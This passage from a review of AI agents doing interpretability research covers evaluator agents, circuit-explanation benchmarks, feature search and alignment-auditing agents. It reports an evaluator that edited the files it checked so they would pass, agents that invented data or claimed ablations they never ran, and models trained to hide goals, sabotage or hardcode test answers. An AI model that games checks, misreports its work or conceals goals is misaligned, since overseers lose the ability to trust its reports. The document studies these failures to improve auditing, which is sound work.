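In the real GPT-2 circuit, the other name movers were closer to head 10.0, also a name mover, than heads from other groups were.

### Another tie

Haklay and colleagues scored four kinds of grouping this way: random ones, the published ones, the agent's and the one-shot baseline's.

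| Task | Random | Experts | Agent, average | One-shot, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

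The greater-than task is missing. It couldn't have had an expert score for its heads, because all eight belong to one published group.

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, so they found some real structure. The agent averages 0.11 and 0.07 higher on the two indirect-object tasks, but scores varied by about that much from run to run. The one-shot baseline is ahead by 0.01 to 0.04 on the other three tasks. This second tie is informative because errors in the published answers can't have caused it, though memory could still have helped both systems.

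The experts' groupings score higher than both systems' averages on four of the five tasks and tie with the one-shot average on colored objects. Their scores are still low for a maximum of 1, partly because some groups contain only one head. Four of Pythia's seven published groups are like this, and if their heads count as 0, even a perfect grouping of the other ten heads can't score above 0.71.

The swap score could also help researchers choose between repeated runs. Haklay and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, to check whether groupings with better swap scores also agreed more with the published groups. The correlation was 0.74 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, so, ignoring ties, the two measures would put a random pair of runs in the same order about 87% of the time. It was between 0.32 and 0.51 for acronyms, colored objects and entity tracking, and only 0.03 for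 Pythia, where choosing by swap score would be little better than choosing at random.

This makes best-of-n selection possible without an answer key. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the best one-shot run matched the experts' 0.21, while the agent's best run reached 0.12. Running the one-shot method several times and keeping the most coherent grouping might be a better use of computation than one long investigation, although the comparison did not give the two systems equal budgets. The swaps also require computation. Eighteen heads form 153 pairs, and two swaps per pair on 40 examples take about 12,000 runs of GPT-2 small. For the 61 heads in entity tracking, the same procedure would take about 146,000 runs of a 7B model.

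The score doesn't account for the content of the explanations, which is a serious gap. If an agent grouped every head correctly but swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, its score would stay the same. The score can also treat weak heads as similar, because exchanging two heads that barely affect the answer changes little. And it can treat two heads as different when they do the same job in distant layers, because each has learned to read the model's activity at its own layer. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves all the problems they found.

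### Checking how the agent got there

None of these scores measures whether the agent's experiments support its conclusion. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by its code and evidence as well as its written report. Chenhao Tan, one of the researchers, gave a reason for this in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Tan said that agents could already carry out such research when told to, and that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing and trusting their work.

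The team built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator based on Claude Code, which works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions in three areas:

- Coherence: do the conclusions match the recorded results, did the researcher follow the plan, and are the effects large enough to matter?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh session get the same results from the plan and code? The fresh session can't see the final report, so it can't copy the conclusions.
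- Generalizability: do the findings hold for another model or for new data?

Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 projects: ten replications of known results by agents, ten investigations of open questions by agents, and ten projects written by people. In one replication, an agent had to find the indirect-object circuit, and it reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But when the agent tested its circuit alone, the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result. A judge who compared the conclusion with the original paper without examining the process might have marked it correct.

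In another project, on how models recognise unanswerable questions, disabling the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. In a third project, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its acronym circuit without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. The replication on the full dataset got a higher correlation of 0.72.

Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These figures overstate how often individual checks failed, because each project faced many checks and had to pass each one in three separate runs. The consistency checks, which are part of coherence, failed 27.3% of the time on average. Five independent checks with that failure rate would produce at least one failure in about 80% of projects.

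MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of judgments. It found 67 of the 87 problems they reported and 51 they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the report or could not run the code. MechEvalAgent usually evaluated an agent's project in under 30 minutes, while people took 2.2 hours on average across all projects.

The evidence for MechEvalAgent's accuracy is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The three reviewers were members of the team, and each project had only one reviewer. The same reviewers rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's work at over 4.7 out of 5. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, until the team restricted its access. It can also miss problems that take a broader view to notice. In one project, a human reviewer noticed that the reported importance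 of a neuron came from a single translation task instead of an average over all of them.

Under a check of this kind, Haklay and colleagues' agent could gain marks for testing companies as well as people, and lose marks for the evolutionary explanation of head 9.9. But a careful investigation can end with the same explanation as a single pass over fixed results, so better marks for process would make the agent's explanation easier to trust without showing that the extra experiments had made it more accurate.

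## HYVE: explaining circuits whose answers are known

An agent that explains a famous circuit may be repeating the published answer from memory. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues therefore introduced AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small circuits that a language model is unlikely to have memorised. Each circuit carries out a short program, and the right explanation follows from that program. The team tested its own agent, HYVE (short for "hypothesize, validate, explain"), on these circuits and removed parts of the agent to see how much each contributed. The SAGE study did not include a test of this second kind.

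### From a program to a natural-looking network

The networks come from Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, who made them in three steps.

1. They took a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and 59 came from an existing collection.
2. They turned the program into a transformer with a compiler called Tracr. Every component of the result has a clear job, but most of the weights are zero, so it looks nothing like a network that learned its task.
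3. They trained a second network to do the same task with the same division of labor. It has up to four attention heads per layer, so some heads have no job at all.

One of the programs returns the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" at each position. For "c x a", it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in layer 0 detects each "x", and an attention head in layer 1 computes the fraction.

The training in step 3 relies on swaps like those in activation patching. Let $\mathrm{Int}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of network $M$ on input $b$ when component $V$ takes the activation it would have on another input $s$. The first penalty makes the new network $L$ respond to a swap as the compiled network $H$ does:

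$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{Int}(H, b, s, V),\ \mathrm{Int}(L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

Here $\Pi(V)$ is the component of $L$ that should play the role of $V$. Suppose the input is "c x a" and the layer 0 MLP is given the activation it has on "c b a", which contains no "x". The compiled network then outputs 0, 0, 0, and the new network must output the same.

With this penalty alone, the new network could still do part of the work in components outside the circuit. A second penalty discourages that. For any component $U$ outside the circuit, a swap should leave the correct answer $y_b$ unchanged:

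$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{Int}(L, b, s, U)\big)$$

A third penalty applies to ordinary mistakes on the task. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. Training took about one to eight hours per network on a single GPU.

The new networks have weights much closer to those of ordinary trained networks but are still far simpler than a language model. Each does a single task and has too few features for them to overlap as they do in large models.

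### Five roles for 163 components

Gupta and colleagues warned that their collection, unlike FIND, was not suitable for evaluating descriptions in words. Khan and colleagues added the missing descriptions by hand. They traced each of the 163 components to the part of the program it implements, summarized its job in a sentence and assigned it one of five roles.

| Role | Kind of component | Number | Job |
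|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | 72 | Transforms the value at each position, such as by doubling it |
| Combiner | MLP | 33 | Merges two or more earlier results |
| Indicator | MLP | 15 | Detects a property of one token |
| Aggregator | Attention head | 32 | Summarises several positions, such as by counting |
| Router | Attention head | 11 | Copies content from one position to another |

HYVE receives a circuit's list of components and a few example inputs with their outputs. It has to name each component's role, describe what the component does and work out the whole circuit's task. Component descriptions get no, half or full credit, and task descriptions are marked right or wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both judge every answer, and the lower score counts. On a sample of ten circuits, this lower score agreed well with the lower of two human scores. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance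 agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for tasks.

A method can score fairly well on role accuracy without examining any components. Labeling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator gets 104 of 163 right, or 64%.

An agent can also identify the task correctly without understanding the circuit. In one task, the input 2, 4, 6 gives 6, 12, 18, and a few more examples of different lengths would show that the network multiplies each number by the length of the list. HYVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with what it has found about the components. The description score is therefore the best guide to how well HYVE understood the circuit.

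### Following the fraction of "x"

HYVE explains one component at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone, it explained the MLP in the "x" circuit as follows.

1. Observe. HYVE wrote a plan and then Python code to record the MLP's output for different letters. The outputs for "x" and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, while the outputs for the other letters were within 0.07 of one another.
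2. Hypothesise. It proposed that the MLP detects whether the token is "x".
3. Validate. It replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and then did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, so the network behaved almost as if the letter itself had changed.
4. Classify. HYVE saw the list of five roles only at this point, after it had finished testing, and correctly chose "indicator".
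5. Summarise. After explaining both components, it correctly described the task as computing the running proportion of "x".

If a test refutes a hypothesis, HYVE returns to step 2 with the refuted claim in its prompt. It can try up to three hypotheses per component and is instructed to treat an unclear result as a refutation.

HYVE did less well on the attention head. It correctly wrote that the head computes the running fraction, but added that the head attends preferentially to "x". The program gives every earlier position equal weight, so this description got half credit.

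HYVE's test could not have exposed the mistake. It replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much the network's answer changed. At most, this shows that the head matters, which was already given in HYVE's instructions for every listed component. Inspecting the attention weights would have been more informative. In "c x a", equal weights average the signals 0, 1 and 0 to 1/3, the correct fraction. If the head gave "x" twice the weight of the other letters, the average would be 1/2.

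### Results with four backbones

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description score | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Tokens, millions | 19.1 | 37.4 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Cost of all 84 circuits | $77 | $148 | $34 | about 10 GPU-hours |

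Qwen's role accuracy is only 3 points higher than that of the rule that ignores the circuit, and Claude's is 15 points higher. The best description scores are just under 0.6, where an agent whose descriptions were all half right would score 0.5. So HYVE usually finds something true about a component but often gets part of the mechanism wrong.

Khan and colleagues also ran each backbone three times on 31 of the circuits. The backbones ranked in the same order as on the full benchmark, with average task accuracy of 86% for Gemini, 72% for Claude, 58% for GPT-5.4 and 29% for Qwen. Differences of a few points in the table are less reliable. Claude's 3-point lead over Gemini in role accuracy comes from about five components, and the two are nearly tied on descriptions.

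Claude used about 230,000 tokens per component and Gemini about 83,000. Claude's run cost more than four times as much, but its explanations were no better. Among these backbones, the number of tokens an agent used was a poor predictor of explanation quality, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison of DAFI with Claude Code.

### What validation adds

The tests that remove parts of HYVE are more informative because they keep the backbone the same. Removing observation or validation lowered task accuracy by 1 to 18 points. Validation alone added 3 points for GPT-5.4, 10 for Claude, 14 for Gemini and 1 for Qwen.

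The repeated runs give a rough idea of which of these gains could be noise. Across three runs, task accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points for GPT-5.4, 5 for Claude and 1 for Gemini. If the noise is independent across circuits, these standard deviations are multiplied by $\sqrt{31/84} \approx 0.61$ on the full benchmark. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run.

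| | Gain from validation, points | Expected noise in the comparison, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.9 |

GPT-5.4's gain is no larger than the noise. Qwen's three runs had identical scores, but its 1-point gain comes from a single circuit, which is too little to support a conclusion. Gemini's gain is well above the noise and Claude's probably is too, although a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain.

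The strength of the evidence that these gains would carry over to other circuits also depends on how many answers validation made worse. Gemini's 14-point gain is a net gain of about 12 circuits. A sign test gives p < 0.001 if validation fixed 12 answers and spoiled none, but p = 0.02 if it fixed 18 and spoiled 6. For Claude's net gain of about 8 circuits, fixing 14 and spoiling 6 would give p = 0.12.

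This is some of the best evidence so far that experiments improve explanations. However, the gains are in task accuracy, which depends partly on the examples. Also, no removal lowered accuracy by more than 18 points, so Gemini would still have described at least 65% of tasks correctly with only one of its two kinds of experiment.

Removing validation removes both the interventions and the chance to revise, because HYVE revises a hypothesis only after a test refutes it. Without validation, it gets one hypothesis instead of up to three. The gain from validation could come from the interventions, the extra attempts or both. In a compute-matched baseline, the model would use the same number of tokens to write several untested hypotheses and keep the one that best fits the observations and examples.

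Validation cost at most about $3 per additional correct task with Gemini, $18 with Claude and $31 with GPT-5.4. These are upper bounds because they count the cost of the whole run, including the tokens used by observation and the other stages.

### Where the loop breaks

Khan and colleagues traced HYVE's failures by examining its work on 17 components from ten circuits. Observations fully supported the hypothesis for 16 of the 17 components with each of the three commercial models, but for only 7 with Qwen, mostly because Qwen added details it had not observed.

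A hypothesis that fits the observations can still be wrong, especially if the observations are vague. In a circuit that detects spam keywords, HYVE recorded high, stable activity in a small set of an MLP's neurons. This is consistent with many functions, but HYVE's explanation was that the MLP collects information from earlier tokens. An MLP processes each position separately, so it can't do this on its own.

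The validation plans were weaker than the hypotheses. Two people rated how well each plan would test the claim, from 0 (no test) to 2 (a full test), and the lower rating counted. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. The spam plan got a middle rating because it tested whether the MLP was important but ignored the claim about earlier tokens. These ratings are less reliable than the main scores because the two raters agreed only modestly (κ = 0.37).

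Good plans also need working code, and GPT-5.4 did worst at writing it. Only 52% of its code ran without error, compared with 93% of Claude's. The errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misuse of the supplied functions, and positions miscounted because of the marker at the start of each input. Some runs failed only because the code did not store its output in a variable with the required name. Such mistakes are unrelated to understanding circuits, and better tools could prevent many of them.

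HYVE allows up to five attempts at running each experiment's code. If each attempt had an independent 52% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. Yet Khan and colleagues attribute many of GPT-5.4's failures to reach a supported hypothesis to failed code. The model probably makes the same mistake several times on one component, so more attempts would help less than a different way of writing the experiment.

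The gains from validation fit this account, since they were large for the two models whose code usually ran and small for the two whose code often failed. But there were only four models, and the repeated runs make the pattern less clear. On the 31 circuits, Gemini got 86% of the tasks right even though only 64% of its code ran. It may have solved many of those tasks from the examples.

### Agents without a fixed procedure

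HYVE must include at least one causal intervention in every validation experiment. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code without HYVE's fixed stages, and it intervened causally in only 15 of 31 cases. In the other 16, it explained the circuit without changing anything inside the network to see what happened. Those explanations rest on weaker evidence, though they may still be correct. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent likewise rarely used its steering tool.

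Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes similar problems in everyday work. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used agents for its research for several months. Software agents can check their work by running tests, but a research agent has no such check to tell it when an experiment is complete or whether the result is right. In Goodfire's experience, agents err on the side of optimism, in three ways:

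- They cut corners. When a bug or a blocked download stops an agent from getting real data, it may make up data and plot the trend it expected.
- They put a positive spin on failure. One agent described an F1 score of 0.5, a mediocre result on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, as a "meaningful signal". Others highlight the one input in a hundred that worked.
- They mistake bugs for discoveries, for example by accepting an accuracy of 100% without suspecting an error.

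Tan reports a related failure in which agents claim to have run ablation studies that do not appear in their code.

HYVE guards against some of this by treating unclear results as refutations. But the model that proposed the hypothesis also decides whether the evidence supports it. Goodfire recommends having a second agent review the work during or after the experiment, and gives an example in which GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. A critic also uses tokens, but HYVE might benefit more from one that rejected weak validation plans before any code ran than from a third hypothesis.

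Goodfire's main advice is to let agents work in a notebook, where loaded models and variables stay in memory and the agent can fix one step without repeating the others. HYVE instead runs each piece of code in a fresh process, so the code must redefine everything except the model and a few supplied functions. This may have contributed to the errors, though Goodfire bases its advice on experience and gives no measurements.

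Goodfire also suggests running several agents on the same open question. If they try different approaches, one may find something useful, and if they agree, the result counts as a replication. But agents built on the same underlying model can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. Someone has to check all the results, and Goodfire already considers human checking the main bottleneck.

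The company expects that researchers will soon be able to predictably improve their understanding of a model by using more computation. HYVE's improvements are not yet predictable, since the same validation stage added 14 points with one backbone and 1 point with another.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

To test whether HYVE works on an ordinary language model, Khan and colleagues gave it ten components that Llama-3-8B may use to complete sums such as "12+30+7=". Most came from a circuit that a member of the HYVE team and three other researchers described in 2025, after the reported training cutoffs of the models that ran HYVE. That work did not specify each component's role, so the HYVE team determined the roles with new interventions on 99 sums that Llama gets right.

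Two of the three numbers have a simple route to the end of the sum, where Llama predicts the answer. Head 16.21 puts 98% of its attention on the first number, and accuracy falls from 100% to 19% when its output is set to zero. Head 15.13 does the same job for the second number. The third number has one main head and two backups:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 15.31 only | 98% |
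| 15.3 only | 75% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12% |

With Claude as the backbone, HYVE first proposed that head 16.1 was a main route for the third number, because the head attends mostly to that number. Switching the head off did not lower accuracy, so HYVE rejected this hypothesis. It then proposed that the head was a backup and switched it off together with the other two heads, which caused a large further drop in accuracy. A single pass over attention patterns would probably have ended with the first, mistaken hypothesis.

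The team also included four late components that look important but have little or no effect when removed. The clearest example is the MLP in layer 31. Under the logit lens, the right answer is among its top five tokens for 57% of the sums, but removing the MLP lowers accuracy by only one point.

Three people rated the descriptions:

| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
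| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the highest task accuracy on the small circuits but did worst here, often because it treated a logit-lens score or an attention pattern as proof that a component affects the answer. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but Gemini's fall from first to last suggests that success on small synthetic circuits poorly predicts success on a real model.

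HYVE's standard instructions may have made the test harder. They present all the listed components as causally relevant, so if the team kept this wording, an agent had to contradict its instructions to describe the four late components correctly. The reference roles are also somewhat uncertain. The evidence that the MLPs in layers 29 and 31 are redundant comes mainly from removing components one at a time, and head 16.1 also looked useless when removed alone.

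In both tests, HYVE started with a list of components that researchers had already picked out. The 84 synthetic circuits have fewer than two components on average, and none has more than ten. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, and HYVE had to explain only ten of these. Claude cost an average of about $0.91 per component on the synthetic circuits. At that rate, explaining all 1,056 components in Llama-3-8B would cost around $960, and the explanations would describe only what each component does in three-number sums.

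## Searching whole models: many investigations in parallel

Someone who suspects that a model has learned something unwanted usually has no ready-made list of components like HYVE's, and has to find the relevant component, or even the behavior, before explaining it. More computation can then be used to try more candidates and starting points, as well as to study each one more thoroughly. InterpAgent's FeatureFinder does this kind of search, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) turned it into a test with reference answers.

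### Finding one feature among 131,072

In each of the benchmark's 20 tasks, the agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese, tax filing or weather forecasts. It has to search the 131,072 features of an SAE trained on layer 9 or 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents the concept. This is the reverse of the usual problem of finding a description for a known feature.

The agent writes contrasting texts, for example a Portuguese sentence, its Spanish translation and an English sentence about Portugal. A tool accepts up to 64 texts at a time. It either lists the features that activate most strongly or measures features that the agent names. The agent can repeat this as often as it likes within an hour before it submits one feature. Tan and colleagues then score the feature in three ways:

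- Rank compares its position among all 131,072 features, on texts that express the concept, with the position of a reference feature. If the average positions are $r_f$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$, the score is $100 \times 2r_{\text{ref}}/(r_f + r_{\text{ref}})$, so matching the reference earns 100.
- Activation is $100(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability that the feature activates more on a text that expresses the concept than on a control text. Most controls are near misses, such as English texts about Portuguese.
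- Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in Gemma's writing when the researchers amplify the feature. GPT-4o rates the texts, and the comparison is with no steering or with a random direction, whichever rates higher.

Ten agents attempted every task three times. The table shows the reference features and six of the agents, with the average number of texts and features each agent tried per investigation.

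| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering | Texts written | Features tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | | |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 78 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 51 | 14 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 115 | 20 |
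| GLM-5.2 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 33 | 40 |

Kimi K3, the best agent, trails the reference features by 19.7 points overall. Steering accounts for 9.2 of these, rank for 8.6 and activation for only 2.0. Agents can evidently find features that respond to the right texts, but those features often have little effect on what the model writes.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Tan and colleagues used the evaluation texts when they validated most of the reference features, which inflates the reference's activation score. They also adjusted the steering strength for the agents' features to keep the output coherent but used a fixed strength for the reference features, so the two sets may not have been steered equally hard.

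The rank score can also be very low for a feature that works well. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese had an average position of 643, in the top 0.5% of the SAE. The reference feature averaged 13, so Sol scored 4 out of 100 on rank. Yet Sol's feature separated the Portuguese texts from the controls perfectly and steered Gemma into Portuguese slightly better than the reference did (88.8 compared with 85.0).

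### More searching, no better features

Sol wrote three times as many texts as Kimi K3 and scored lower. Across all ten agents, overall score had a rank correlation of about −0.2 with the number of texts written and about 0.2 with the number of features tested. With only ten agents, neither can be distinguished from zero. Scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.80, with a public index of model capability. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show what one model would gain from a longer search.

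Many of the agents' mistakes came from misreading results they already had. Claude Opus 5 did very well on one task, where its candidate feature for cats had an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. It tried "Copycat killer" (44) and "Catalytic converter" (25), worked out that the feature detects the letters "cat", and rejected it. But in a Portuguese investigation, the same model submitted a feature that had activated more strongly on an English sentence (4.5) than on its Portuguese equivalent (3.8). GLM-5.2's feature for clinical symptoms activated at 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this as negligible. Claude Sonnet 5 often had the reference feature in its first list of results but never tested it.

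Four published investigations of Portuguese, each by a different agent, got overall scores of 14, 64, 69 and 95. Testing the four submitted features on one new set of texts would have ruled out the worst. Checking a candidate takes little computation because the concept is known in advance. Tan and colleagues report averages over repeated runs, so the gain from pooling candidates this way is unknown.

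### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

In an alignment audit, the agent isn't told what to look for. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an investigator agent that examines a model with a secret goal. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to pursue this goal and conceal it. The agent can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool and found signs that the model recommends bottled water too often, which it confirmed by testing the model.

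The agent succeeds by identifying the hidden goal, even if it misdescribes every feature it looks at. These audits are therefore weaker evidence about explanations of single components than the studies in earlier sections.

A single investigation found the goal 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, much as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent kept refining bad ones. Anthropic then ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Three of four human teams had solved the same game, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data.

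Anthropic calls both the interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, "key" to winning. But Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on the study, writes that one or the other seemed necessary. If Boyer is right, the interpretability tools matter most to an auditor who can't search the training data and may add little for one who can.

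Both success rates may be too high, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game. The comparison is also between one investigation and many, so it doesn't show that many investigations work better than a single one with the same total budget.

### Why separate starts can help

If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that ten runs all fail is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so at least one succeeds about 65% of the time.

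Now suppose the agent never abandons its first hypothesis, so a run succeeds only if that hypothesis is right. Making the run ten times longer leaves the success rate at 10%, but ten separate runs give ten chances to start with the right one.

Separate runs also use fewer tokens than one long run with the same total number of turns if the agent rereads its whole history at every turn. One investigation that Anthropic published ran to about turn 780. Ten runs of 78 turns would read only about a tenth as many tokens in total. Parallel runs help when an investigation starts badly, but short ones can end too early for a problem that takes hundreds of steps. In the published investigation, the stage for testing alternative hypotheses ran from turn 443 to turn 530, which no 78-turn run would have reached.

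The 65% also assumes that every model is equally hard to audit. An average success rate over many models can hide large differences between them:

| Success rate of a single run | Average for one run | At least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every model | 10% | 65% |
| 20% on half the models, 0% on the rest | 10% | 45% |
| 100% on one model in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% |

In the last case, repeating the same investigation is a waste of money, and only a different method would help.

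### Recognising the right answer

Ten reports are useful only if someone can tell which one is right. Picking one at random brings the success rate back to 10%. A majority vote could do even worse if most of the runs share a mistake.

When only 10% of investigations succeed, even a fairly good reviewer can accept more wrong reports than right ones. Ten reports contain on average one right answer and nine wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones would accept, on average, 0.8 right answers and 0.9 wrong ones.

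Judging by Anthropic's figures, the outer agent probably failed quite often to recognise the right answer, either overlooking or rejecting it. According to Boyer, it started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each had a 13% chance of containing the hidden goal, at least one would contain it 75% of the time, yet the outer agent succeeded only 42% of the time. It could also investigate further and combine partial findings, which should have raised its success rate. This inference relies on Boyer's account of the set-up.

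For now, people do much of the work of recognising real problems in what the agents find. Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The task was easier because the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did.

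### AuditBench: useful evidence that agents don't use

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on many more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all 56 not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

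The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also uses. It wrote 25,000 tokens per investigation and then listed ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools. A run counted as a success if a language model that was given the answer judged any of the ten guesses correct. This makes the success rates generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

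With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three extra tools let it set the opening words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue plain text outside the chat format. When the agent had to operate these tools itself, they did not raise the success rate, which was 34.5% to 35.0%. When a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the tools and returned all the results, success rose to 51.6% with set opening words, 53.2% with user messages and 58.0% with plain text.

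This is another case where breadth helped, because each call tries many inputs instead of one. However, the comparison doesn't match compute. The 25,000-token limit excludes tool outputs, so the agents with the improved tools used far more computation. The gains also came mostly from models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of twelve lowered it.

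Sheshadri and colleagues call the broader problem a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool finds relevant evidence but the agent's success rate doesn't improve. They give three reasons for the gap.

1. Agents neglect the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never called it.
2. Noisy results distract them. Some agents could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool. Those that did so questioned the model about a third as often as the chat-only agent, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Their success rate fell to 30.9%.
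3. They fail to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. An SAE tool found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

The SAE tool helped little overall. It ran 50 general prompts through the model, collected the most active features and used a language model to filter out incoherent ones. Its best-known success was on a model that is skeptical of AI regulation. The chat-only agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs, while the agent with SAE features identified it in 8, because features about AI governance led it to ask about specific policies. But this model was among the 12 on which the team had developed its tools, so the result may not carry over to new models. Three other tools also succeeded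 more often on this model, in 14 or 15 runs.

The two studies audited different models, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim that interpretability tools were key. In AuditBench, the five tools that use the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the tools lowered average success by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, so a behavior that arose in ordinary training could be harder to find than any of the behaviors they trained in.
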